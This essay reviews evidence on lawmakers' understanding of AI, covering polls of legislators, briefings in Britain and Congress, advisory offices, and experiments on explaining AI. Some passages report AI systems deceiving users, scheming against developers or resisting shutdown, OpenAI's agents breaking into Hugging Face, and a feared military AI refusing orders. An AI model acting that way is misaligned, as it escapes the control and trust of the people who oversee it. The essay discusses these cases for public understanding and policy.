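A legislature can question a company's chief executive in public, and in many countries it can also demand the company's documents. Lawmakers can use these powers well only if they know what to ask for and can recognize an evasive answer. Nobody seems to have tested a representative sample of lawmakers on their knowledge of AI and published the scores, so it is hard to say how many can do this. The available evidence is weaker, consisting of lawmakers' ratings of themselves, the recollections of people who brief and train them, their own remarks, and reports on how their offices use AI.

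### How lawmakers rate themselves

Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll of 108 British MPs. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, but 44% felt optimistic about it, so at least a fifth were optimistic without feeling that they understood. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials of US counties, cities and townships in 2022 and about as many in 2023. Just over half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% did, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Downs's theory of rational ignorance would predict that officials who expect no such decisions have little to gain from studying AI.

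These polls are more than three years old, and self-ratings are a much less reliable measure of knowledge than a test. In the Rutgers survey, Americans who used AI every day were much more confident than other people but hardly more knowledgeable. A lawmaker who says she doesn't understand AI may have read enough to see how much she is missing, and may know more than a colleague who feels well informed because he uses a chatbot.

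It would be hard to get many policymakers to take a test of what they know about AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, fewer than 2%. A quiz would probably get even fewer responses, since legislators who fear that a bad score might get out have good reason not to take it. An anonymous poll of Ohio's legislature in March 2026 got answers from 40 of its 132 members, but its questions were about use and policy, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most respondents used AI in their work, and 38% were undecided about whether the government should use more of it, though a well-informed person could also be undecided.

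Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all of its members and staff to plan their AI training. According to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, the survey found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in awareness of how AI is governed. Because it was designed for planning courses, the survey can't show whether members know more than their constituents.

### ControlAI's briefings in the British parliaments

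The most detailed account of lawmakers' misunderstandings comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only their staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, the House of Lords 35%, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. García Martínez has an interest in showing that such briefings are needed, and she chose which conversations to report.

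In an earlier post about the first 70 briefings, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had mostly used a chatbot occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. She seems to have based this estimate on conversation, not a quiz.

Some of what she heard was mistaken. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. Some people assumed that only a conscious or evil system would scheme against its developers, but a system could do so because a hidden strategy serves its goal better than the intended one. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", which underestimated it even then.

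Another remark is harder to call wrong. One parliamentarian said that a board would stop its company from developing a system with unacceptable risks. García Martínez treats this as a belief to challenge, and she may be right that boards often fail. But it is a prediction about how companies behave, and a former company director in the House of Lords might know more about that than an AI researcher or a campaigner.

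The people she met were not a random sample. She first looked for members with an interest in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction and met those who agreed. Members who accepted a 45-minute briefing may have known more than their colleagues, if the subject already interested them, or less, if they accepted because they felt they needed it. The briefings are therefore good evidence that these misunderstandings existed in Britain's legislatures two years or more after ChatGPT's launch, but they don't reliably show how common the misunderstandings were.

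### What a signature shows

ControlAI asked the parliamentarians it met to sign a statement. The statement cites the warning by scientists and company heads that AI could cause human extinction, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw it early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. The number then rose steadily to between 40 and 50 as she gave more briefings. After that it rose faster, because signatories introduced her to colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

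Signing shows that a politician was willing to take a public position, which carries some risk, but not that he could explain the problem. García Martínez advises campaigners to begin with the famous signatories of the extinction warning, because a stranger's own claim is unlikely to persuade anyone. A parliamentarian who signs after reading those names is relying on experts he trusts, which is sensible when he can't judge the subject himself but leaves him about as well informed as before. Goldman's argument about followers implies that those who signed because trusted colleagues had done so also add little evidence that the danger is real.

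In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared this campaign with eight other British ones and judged it among the fastest they had found. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which commented on their draft, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

Their figures support a more modest conclusion, that ControlAI signed up MPs about as fast as Zero Hour, the climate campaign they consider the closest match. ControlAI had 125 signatories after 16 months, or about 94 a year, while Zero Hour signed up 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and nearly half of its 93 signatories at Westminster were in the House of Lords. Counting only MPs, ControlAI had about 46 and Zero Hour had 192, which is 35 a year for each. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for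 a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months.

The two writers point out that these other campaigns started with a familiar issue, and some of them with powerful allies, while ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few members had heard of. That is a fair reason to be impressed by its pace. It is also indirect evidence of how little members knew, since a campaign on a familiar issue would not have to begin by explaining the subject.

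In March 2026, MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Defending such an amendment in debate takes more understanding than signing a statement, although ControlAI helped to draft this one.

García Martínez also quotes an American campaigner who writes under the name Mass_Driver. In December 2024 the campaigner met with at least five congressional offices where people were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later he and his colleagues met a member of the House who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model works. In April 2025 the director of a member's local office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is.

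These anecdotes are a weak basis for any claim about Congress, which has 535 voting members. The whistleblower story is about employment law, which many AI researchers would also get wrong. The director may have known what a data centre is and simply wanted a leaflet for constituents. Only the second story clearly shows that a lawmaker did not know a basic fact about AI.

### What members of Congress ask and hear

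*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held on 16 April 2026 with AI executives, academics and policy specialists. Members asked about AI's energy use, fake pornographic images of real people, and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. One worried that a military AI system might refuse to carry out a lethal action on moral grounds. Many were anxious about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

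The members had clearly followed the news, since they already knew why Anthropic had restricted Mythos, which was new at the time. But these questions are evidence of their concerns more than their knowledge, and someone could ask any of them while believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Follow-up questions would better show what members understand. When a policy specialist told Crane and his colleagues that he did not think AI would kill us, a well-prepared member might have asked what safety test result would change his mind.

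Congress heard a much more alarming view on 16 September, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Greek edition of HuffPost notes that there was no transcript or sworn testimony, so outsiders know only what participants told reporters afterwards.

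Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). According to a fuller account by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), Sanders had invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans would be serious, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

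Kennedy's remark is sensible reasoning about risk and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Hinton's year is open to question. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and none of the speakers Stan names held that view. The senators who attended therefore heard only one side, as they would have at a briefing organised by a company, although these speakers had no AI product to sell.

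Better briefings would not settle every dispute, because senators who know the same facts about AI agents can still disagree about how far the government should intervene. Kennedy asked the Senate to quickly pass a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control, but Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, refused consent, and the bill stalled.

Members of Congress depend heavily on their aides. IFS's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the number of aides at about 12,000 and their average age at 27. In the survey it describes, 57% of the aides who answered wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* adds that 37% preferred federal rules alone, and that Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The survey measured aides' preferences but not whether they could describe what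 the rules would regulate.

### Lawmakers and staff who ask a chatbot

Many congressional offices now get some of their information from AI. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Background research was the most common use, at 42%. The share who said AI informed their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%, about the same as the shares for experts and web searches. Republicans were more likely to use AI daily (69%) than Democrats (57%).

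*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert, though he says you can't know whether it is completely right. One aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Another office pasted a chatbot's reply into the public record of a defence bill with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

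The House bars staff from giving chatbots information about constituents and from using them to finalise legislation. Most of the staffers interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody the reporters asked could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* describes the same habit in Sweden, where an analysis suggested that members of parliament had used AI to help produce nearly 10% of their motions in the 2025–26 session.

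Lawmakers who use a chatbot may learn what it does well, but quizzes of ordinary users suggest that they will learn little about how it works. Using one also makes them depend on the companies they regulate. If a committee asks a chatbot which experts to invite to a hearing on AI, a company's product influences who testifies about that company. Nobody has shown that such suggestions are biased.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes non-partisan research for Congress, tested six AI models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the service's director told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The lawmakers were "stunned", which suggests they had expected AI to be much more reliable. One of them, Julie Johnson of Texas, concluded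 that policymakers can't have "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy.

Her caution is reasonable, but a summary could fail because it was badly organised or slightly slanted, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% of the summaries contained falsehoods. The models also improved a great deal over the two years of testing, and the combined figure may reflect old models more than the ones congressional staff now use. A member who concluded from the hearing that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous would be misinterpreting a correct figure, because writing a neutral summary of a bill is different from the tasks that worry security specialists.

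### Why lawmakers don't catch up

Lawmakers have a better reason than voters to learn about AI, as Downs's theory implies, but they have very little time for it. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (Noveck, 2025) reports that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or more than 400 a day for each member. Meanwhile, committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and the agencies that advise Congress have lost 45% of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s.

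British offices are even smaller. García Martínez found that MPs typically had three to five staffers, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords had none. Most staffers who knew little about AI wanted to learn more but said they lacked the time.

AI also competes with everything else on the agenda. In early September 2026, news broke of another incident with OpenAI's agents while the Senate was in recess until the 14th (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Meanwhile, the volume of AI legislation is growing. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 state legislatures in 2026 and describes a draft federal law of nearly 270 pages. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him knowing only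 that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

Congress could hire people who already understand AI, but most of them work for companies that offer salaries and shares it can't match. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says Congress can fund its own support agencies as generously as it likes. But voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members are willing to ask for more.

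Companies willingly explain AI to policymakers free of charge. They also lobby them. Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. Google and Meta also lobby on advertising, privacy and other issues, so only part of their spending concerned AI. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two political funds before the 2026 midterm elections to help unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI development.

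In a post, lgonza counts 314 AI-related meetings that ministers in Britain's science and technology department held between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry outnumbered everyone else in them by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and a meeting doesn't prove influence.

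Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Both parties on average put academics second on ethical and social questions. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But legislators' interest in hearing from academics doesn't bring academics to their offices, whereas companies pay people to go there.

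A company's briefing may be accurate, but a legislator with no other source can't tell what it left out. Kosar says legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they’re not being told".

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had such a broker for 23 years, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to analyse the likely effects of new technologies. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of a dozen members of Congress, balanced between the parties, had to approve them. The office sent full reports to the requesting committees and summaries to every member of Congress. Its work ranged from quick advice to long studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It usually set out several policy options and their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress.

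The office produced about 750 reports, or 33 a year. Its final annual budget was $22 million, so a report cost very roughly $670,000 on average. That budget would be about $45 million in today's money, slightly less than the four companies in Transformer's figures spent on lobbying in 2025.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans under Newt Gingrich won control and promised smaller government. They could cut it without touching any programme that voters used. Critics said its large studies arrived too late and other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans also thought it leaned towards the Democrats.

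Slowness would be a bigger problem for a new office that covered AI, so it would have to publish short updates between its long reports. A slow study could still be useful on questions that change less, such as who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage.

Since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has done some of the old office's work, including assessing technologies. The team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. It lacks the dedicated board of legislators from both parties that gave the old office's reports some protection against charges of bias. Zach Graves, who has argued for bringing the office back, thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million a year.

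Germany kept its equivalent, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag. An academic research institute runs the office, which has advised members of parliament since 1990. Transformer credits it with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. An existing office can evidently respond quickly because it doesn't have to hire experts first. But producing a study early doesn't show that members read it or that it improved German law.

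Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and tests frontier models, sometimes before their release, so it can learn things about them that an office working from published research can't. The government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could attract specialists. But it answers to ministers, and an opposition MP can't order a study from it the way the chair of a congressional committee could from the American office. MPs rely instead on the much smaller Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes short briefings and doesn't test models.

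### An international report and the climate panel

Governments have also tried to pool their expertise. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the survey of research that supplied much of the technical background above. Independent researchers write it under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Outside reviewers and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide the final text. They summarise evidence and don't recommend particular laws.

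People often compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations' environment and weather agencies founded in 1988. The climate panel's scientists also review published research and avoid recommending policies. The main difference is that delegates from the panel's 195 member governments must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers before the panel publishes it.

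Government approval gives the climate panel's summaries unusual authority, since a government can't easily dispute a sentence it approved. The process also takes a long time. The panel finished its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023. The AI report has appeared about once a year, with shorter updates in between, and parts of the February 2026 edition still needed qualifying by November. At the climate panel's pace, the current edition would describe AI from before ChatGPT.

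Experts disagree more about AI's future than climate scientists do about whether greenhouse gases warm the planet. If governments had to approve every sentence about loss of control over AI, they might agree only on something very vague. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, can instead describe the disagreement, so a lawmaker who reads it will at least learn which questions are open. But no government has to accept what it says. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which may turn out to be closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

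There is little evidence that lawmakers use the report. García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who cited it at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 when he warned that risks could come "from the models themselves". But his own department had helped produce it, so his speech is weak evidence about legislators elsewhere. García Martínez recommends the report to campaigners as an authority on loss of control. Most lawmakers probably encounter it this way, through a line in somebody else's briefing, because few have time to read a long technical report, so what they learn from it depends on which line the briefer chose.

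### Fellowships and courses

Fellowships bring technical knowledge into government. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. A fellow can sit in on a company's briefing and tell the member afterwards which claims to doubt. Noveck describes an earlier programme in which the Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 scientists to volunteer from outside Congress, supplying information and questions for over 40 congressional hearings.

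Other programmes train existing staff. Stanford runs an annual boot camp for congressional aides, and MIT holds seminars. MIT invited a policy assistant to a seminar on AI for senior congressional staff, according to a filing with the House Committee on Ethics (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship for mid-career conservative staff. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

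Foundations and other private donors pay for much of this, which is convenient for Congress but makes people suspicious. Transformer reports criticism that the fellowships are too often linked to the technology industry. Horizon has also received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, and critics fear that its fellows will steer members of Congress towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms.

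Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. A member of Congress who needs a fellow to judge technical claims will struggle to notice when the fellow's own claims are slanted, so knowing who pays the fellow and being free to ignore the advice is only a partial safeguard. Taking fellows from programmes with different funders would help more. Kosar also asks why Congress borrows expertise from the private sector when it "can just hire it itself".

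Wilson (2026) trains congressional staff for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-partisan organisation that relies on philanthropy and does not favour any software vendor. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, she told a House subcommittee that staff in every session she has given have said they feel behind, are unsure what the rules allow and don't know how to start using AI. Closing this gap in practical skill would not by itself teach anyone how to regulate a frontier model. She requested $1 million for an independent House office, starting with a staff of six. The House began its own AI training in February 2026, delivered by Microsoft, which also sells the House its chatbot.

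## Experiments that test whether explaining AI works

People who attend a course or briefing on AI have usually chosen to, so they were probably already more interested in it than their colleagues. This makes it hard to tell what the teaching achieved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects) rose from 50% to 70%. But few audiences start at 50%, and there was no comparison group of similar people who heard a talk on another subject.

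In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to read an explanation and others to read something else, or nothing. If the groups are large, they will be similar in education, politics and interest in AI, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards almost certainly comes from what they read.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms

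*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes readers less concerned about present harms, which counting news stories can't show. Its three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, describing AI as a possible catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed between groups in content but not in style.

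People who read headlines about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Among 1,000 readers, the average could rise by 0.28 if the headlines raised 280 people's answers by one step, or 140 people's by two steps, and everyone else's stayed the same. The average therefore doesn't show whether many people changed their minds a little or a few changed them a lot.

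The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A calculation from the published statistics suggests that this result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points.

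Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers usually count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in 20. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass that test on average even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also applied a stricter test, and the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed it.

In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. But respondents could give every danger the highest rating, whereas a minister with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the question of effects on funding, expertise and regulators'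 attention.

### What a warning contains and who gives it

Longer texts may change views more than headlines do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The results on society were about 147,000 times more probable if reading had changed people's views than if it had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change.

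The evidence on whether these readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though that is one of the best-known fears about it. The researchers also compared the readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. They included this group mainly to check that one reading session could change anyone's views.

Their main experiment, which was properly randomised, tested a complaint that critics such as Emily Bender often make about human-like words for AI. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the versions used human-like wording. One included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

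The wording made little or no difference. The evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including who is to blame for harm and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and it was inconclusive on the other. But people hear words like "hallucination" for years, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could matter more than a single session. Someone with half an hour to revise an explanation would still do better to work on the facts than to remove verbs like "think".

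In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises more when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, than when they describe extinction. All four work for organisations that campaign or advise on communication, and their aim was to mobilise the public, which a message can do well without leaving people better informed.

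*Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's pilot study, claims that short explanations increased concern about AI and support for regulation among 100 participants. Such a pilot is weak evidence because people who have just read an explainer can easily guess what answers its writer wants.

Focus groups provide the most direct look at how people react to warnings from company leaders. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

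Before the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like guesswork in the first round now seemed plausible to them.

The comparison between the two scripts doesn't isolate the effect of citing a real incident, though a real incident may well persuade people more than an executive's opinion does. Nobody assigned participants to the scripts at random, and the firm changed other parts of the script as well. For example, the second version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious also gives no figures for the size of the change. To isolate the effect of the incident, a researcher would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same script in the same week, with only that passage different.

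Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for regulation may therefore not need to change what people expect from AI. But this support doesn't show that citizens understand AI, because a person can back an emergency switch without knowing what it would turn off.

### Teaching people to resist a chatbot

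A short warning can help people resist political persuasion by AI, at least for a few minutes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change each person's view. Before the conversation, a randomly selected group read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side.

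People in the control group moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. The effect looks smaller in points, at 1.8 in the first experiment, on housing policy, and 3.2 in the second, on 15 political questions. The second effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

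The warning may have blocked more than half of the chatbot's persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, and people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. Some of the control group's 8.4 points may be this drift rather than persuasion. If so, the chatbot persuaded people less than the figure suggests, and the warning blocked a larger share of that persuasion.

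Participants who had just read about manipulation may also have been reluctant to admit that it had worked on them. The first experiment partly guards against this because it measured a choice between two charities as well as stated opinions. Participants gave all their answers in the same session, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would remember the warning a week later. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when the two researchers posted it in September.

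The warning lowered trust in AI in general by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could range from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.7. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people learned how a chatbot works. Someone could resist the chatbot's arguments and still believe, like 45% of respondents in the Searchlight quiz, that it looks up its answers in a database.

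### Teaching people how AI works

Explaining how an AI system works can make people more suspicious of its answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. In *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave some high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate, but students who had read it rejected more of the correct suggestions.

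The two lessons had different results partly because the tasks differed. The chatbot in the political experiments was always trying to persuade, so general suspicion was enough. In the puzzles, students had to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and knowing that a model predicts words doesn't help much with checking a sum. Users who want to rely on AI sensibly probably need to practice checking its answers as well as learn how it produces them.

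An explanation can also make people more willing to use AI. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because they felt they understood a doctor's decisions better. A brief explanation of how the algorithm reached its decision made them more willing to use it. A similar effect appeared in a field test with Google ads for an app that checks for skin cancer.

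Yet Longoni also co-wrote a well-known paper that seems to conflict with this, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. In one study, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question quiz and said whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm for tasks such as writing a funny story. For every ten additional correct answers, their preference moved about one point towards the human on a seven-point scale.

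The proposed reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. These people did not think AI was better or safer. In another of the studies, people with low scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more, but were still slightly more interested in using it.

All seven studies measured what people already knew and taught them nothing new, so the link between knowledge and willingness is correlational. People who know a lot about AI also tend to know more in general, which could partly explain the link. The link remained when Tully and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge in one study, but unmeasured differences could still contribute to it. American quizzes have found almost no difference in knowledge between regular users and everyone else, which suggests that the link between knowledge and actual use is weak or depends on the sample.

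Only the last study used random assignment, and it did so only for the type of task participants considered. One group considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing a newspaper opinion piece, and the other considered tasks that don't, such as checking the newspaper's facts. Each additional correct answer on a 17-question quiz was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower in the first group and 0.08 points higher in the second. The random assignment shows that the link between knowledge and willingness depends on the task, but not what would happen if someone taught the participants more about AI.

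This matters because businesses and teachers may act on the causal version. According to the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the research suggests that stressing the "magic" of AI can encourage people to adopt it, though they may then overestimate what it can do. Tully and colleagues call for experiments on whether lessons about AI change people's willingness to use it.

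Randomised trials that directly measure people's knowledge of how AI works are hard to find. A simple one would give half of a large sample a two-minute explanation of next-word prediction and the other half an unrelated text. A month later, the researchers would ask everyone what a chatbot does when it answers. They could add a third group that uses a chatbot for an hour without any explanation, because it is still unclear whether using one teaches people anything about how AI works.

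Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a related trial in June, with 1,500 planned participants. One group watches a video about how technology can replace workers, another watches one about how it can make them more productive, and the control group watches one about an unrelated idea in economics. Participants then take a comprehension test and answer questions about jobs, redistribution and AI regulation. By measuring comprehension separately, the researchers can distinguish a video that nobody understood from one that people understood but did not find relevant to policy.

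### Telling people how far experts agree

Teaching a mechanism takes time, so climate researchers have tested simply telling people how many scientists agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message of this kind raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 of a standard deviation, but their belief in the scientific fact itself by only 0.12.

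If opinions follow a bell curve and 500 of 1,000 people would accept the fact without the message, a shift of 0.12 of a standard deviation raises that number by about 48, to 548. The same calculation for perceived agreement puts about 709 people above the group's original midpoint, 209 more than before. Most people who learn that scientists agree do not change their own minds. Some already believed the fact, and others may not trust the scientists.

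News reports can weaken people's sense of how much experts agree, even when the reports include the numbers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They were worse than the others at distinguishing issues on which nearly all the economists agreed from issues that divided the panel, although everyone saw the same counts.

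A consensus message is honest only if experts agree, and whether AI specialists agree depends on the claim. They agree that language models generate text from probabilities and that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods. They broadly agree that nobody can yet fully explain the inner workings of a large model. A report that paired an engineer with someone who thinks chatbots copy their replies from a database would create false balance.

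There is no such agreement about whether AI will be good for society or whether it could cause human extinction. Only a little over half of the experts in recent surveys expected a positive impact on society. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. This median doesn't show that researchers agree, because it could come from a group who all answered 5% or from one split between people who think the danger is negligible and people who think it is large.

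In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This shows that many prominent people held that view, but not what share of all specialists did, because nobody counted those who declined to sign. By contrast, the 97% figure that climate campaigners often quote is a share of climate scientists, so it also gives some idea of how many disagree. On extinction, an explainer could fairly say that many experts take the risk seriously and many others think it far-fetched, and a news report that quotes both sides would be accurate.

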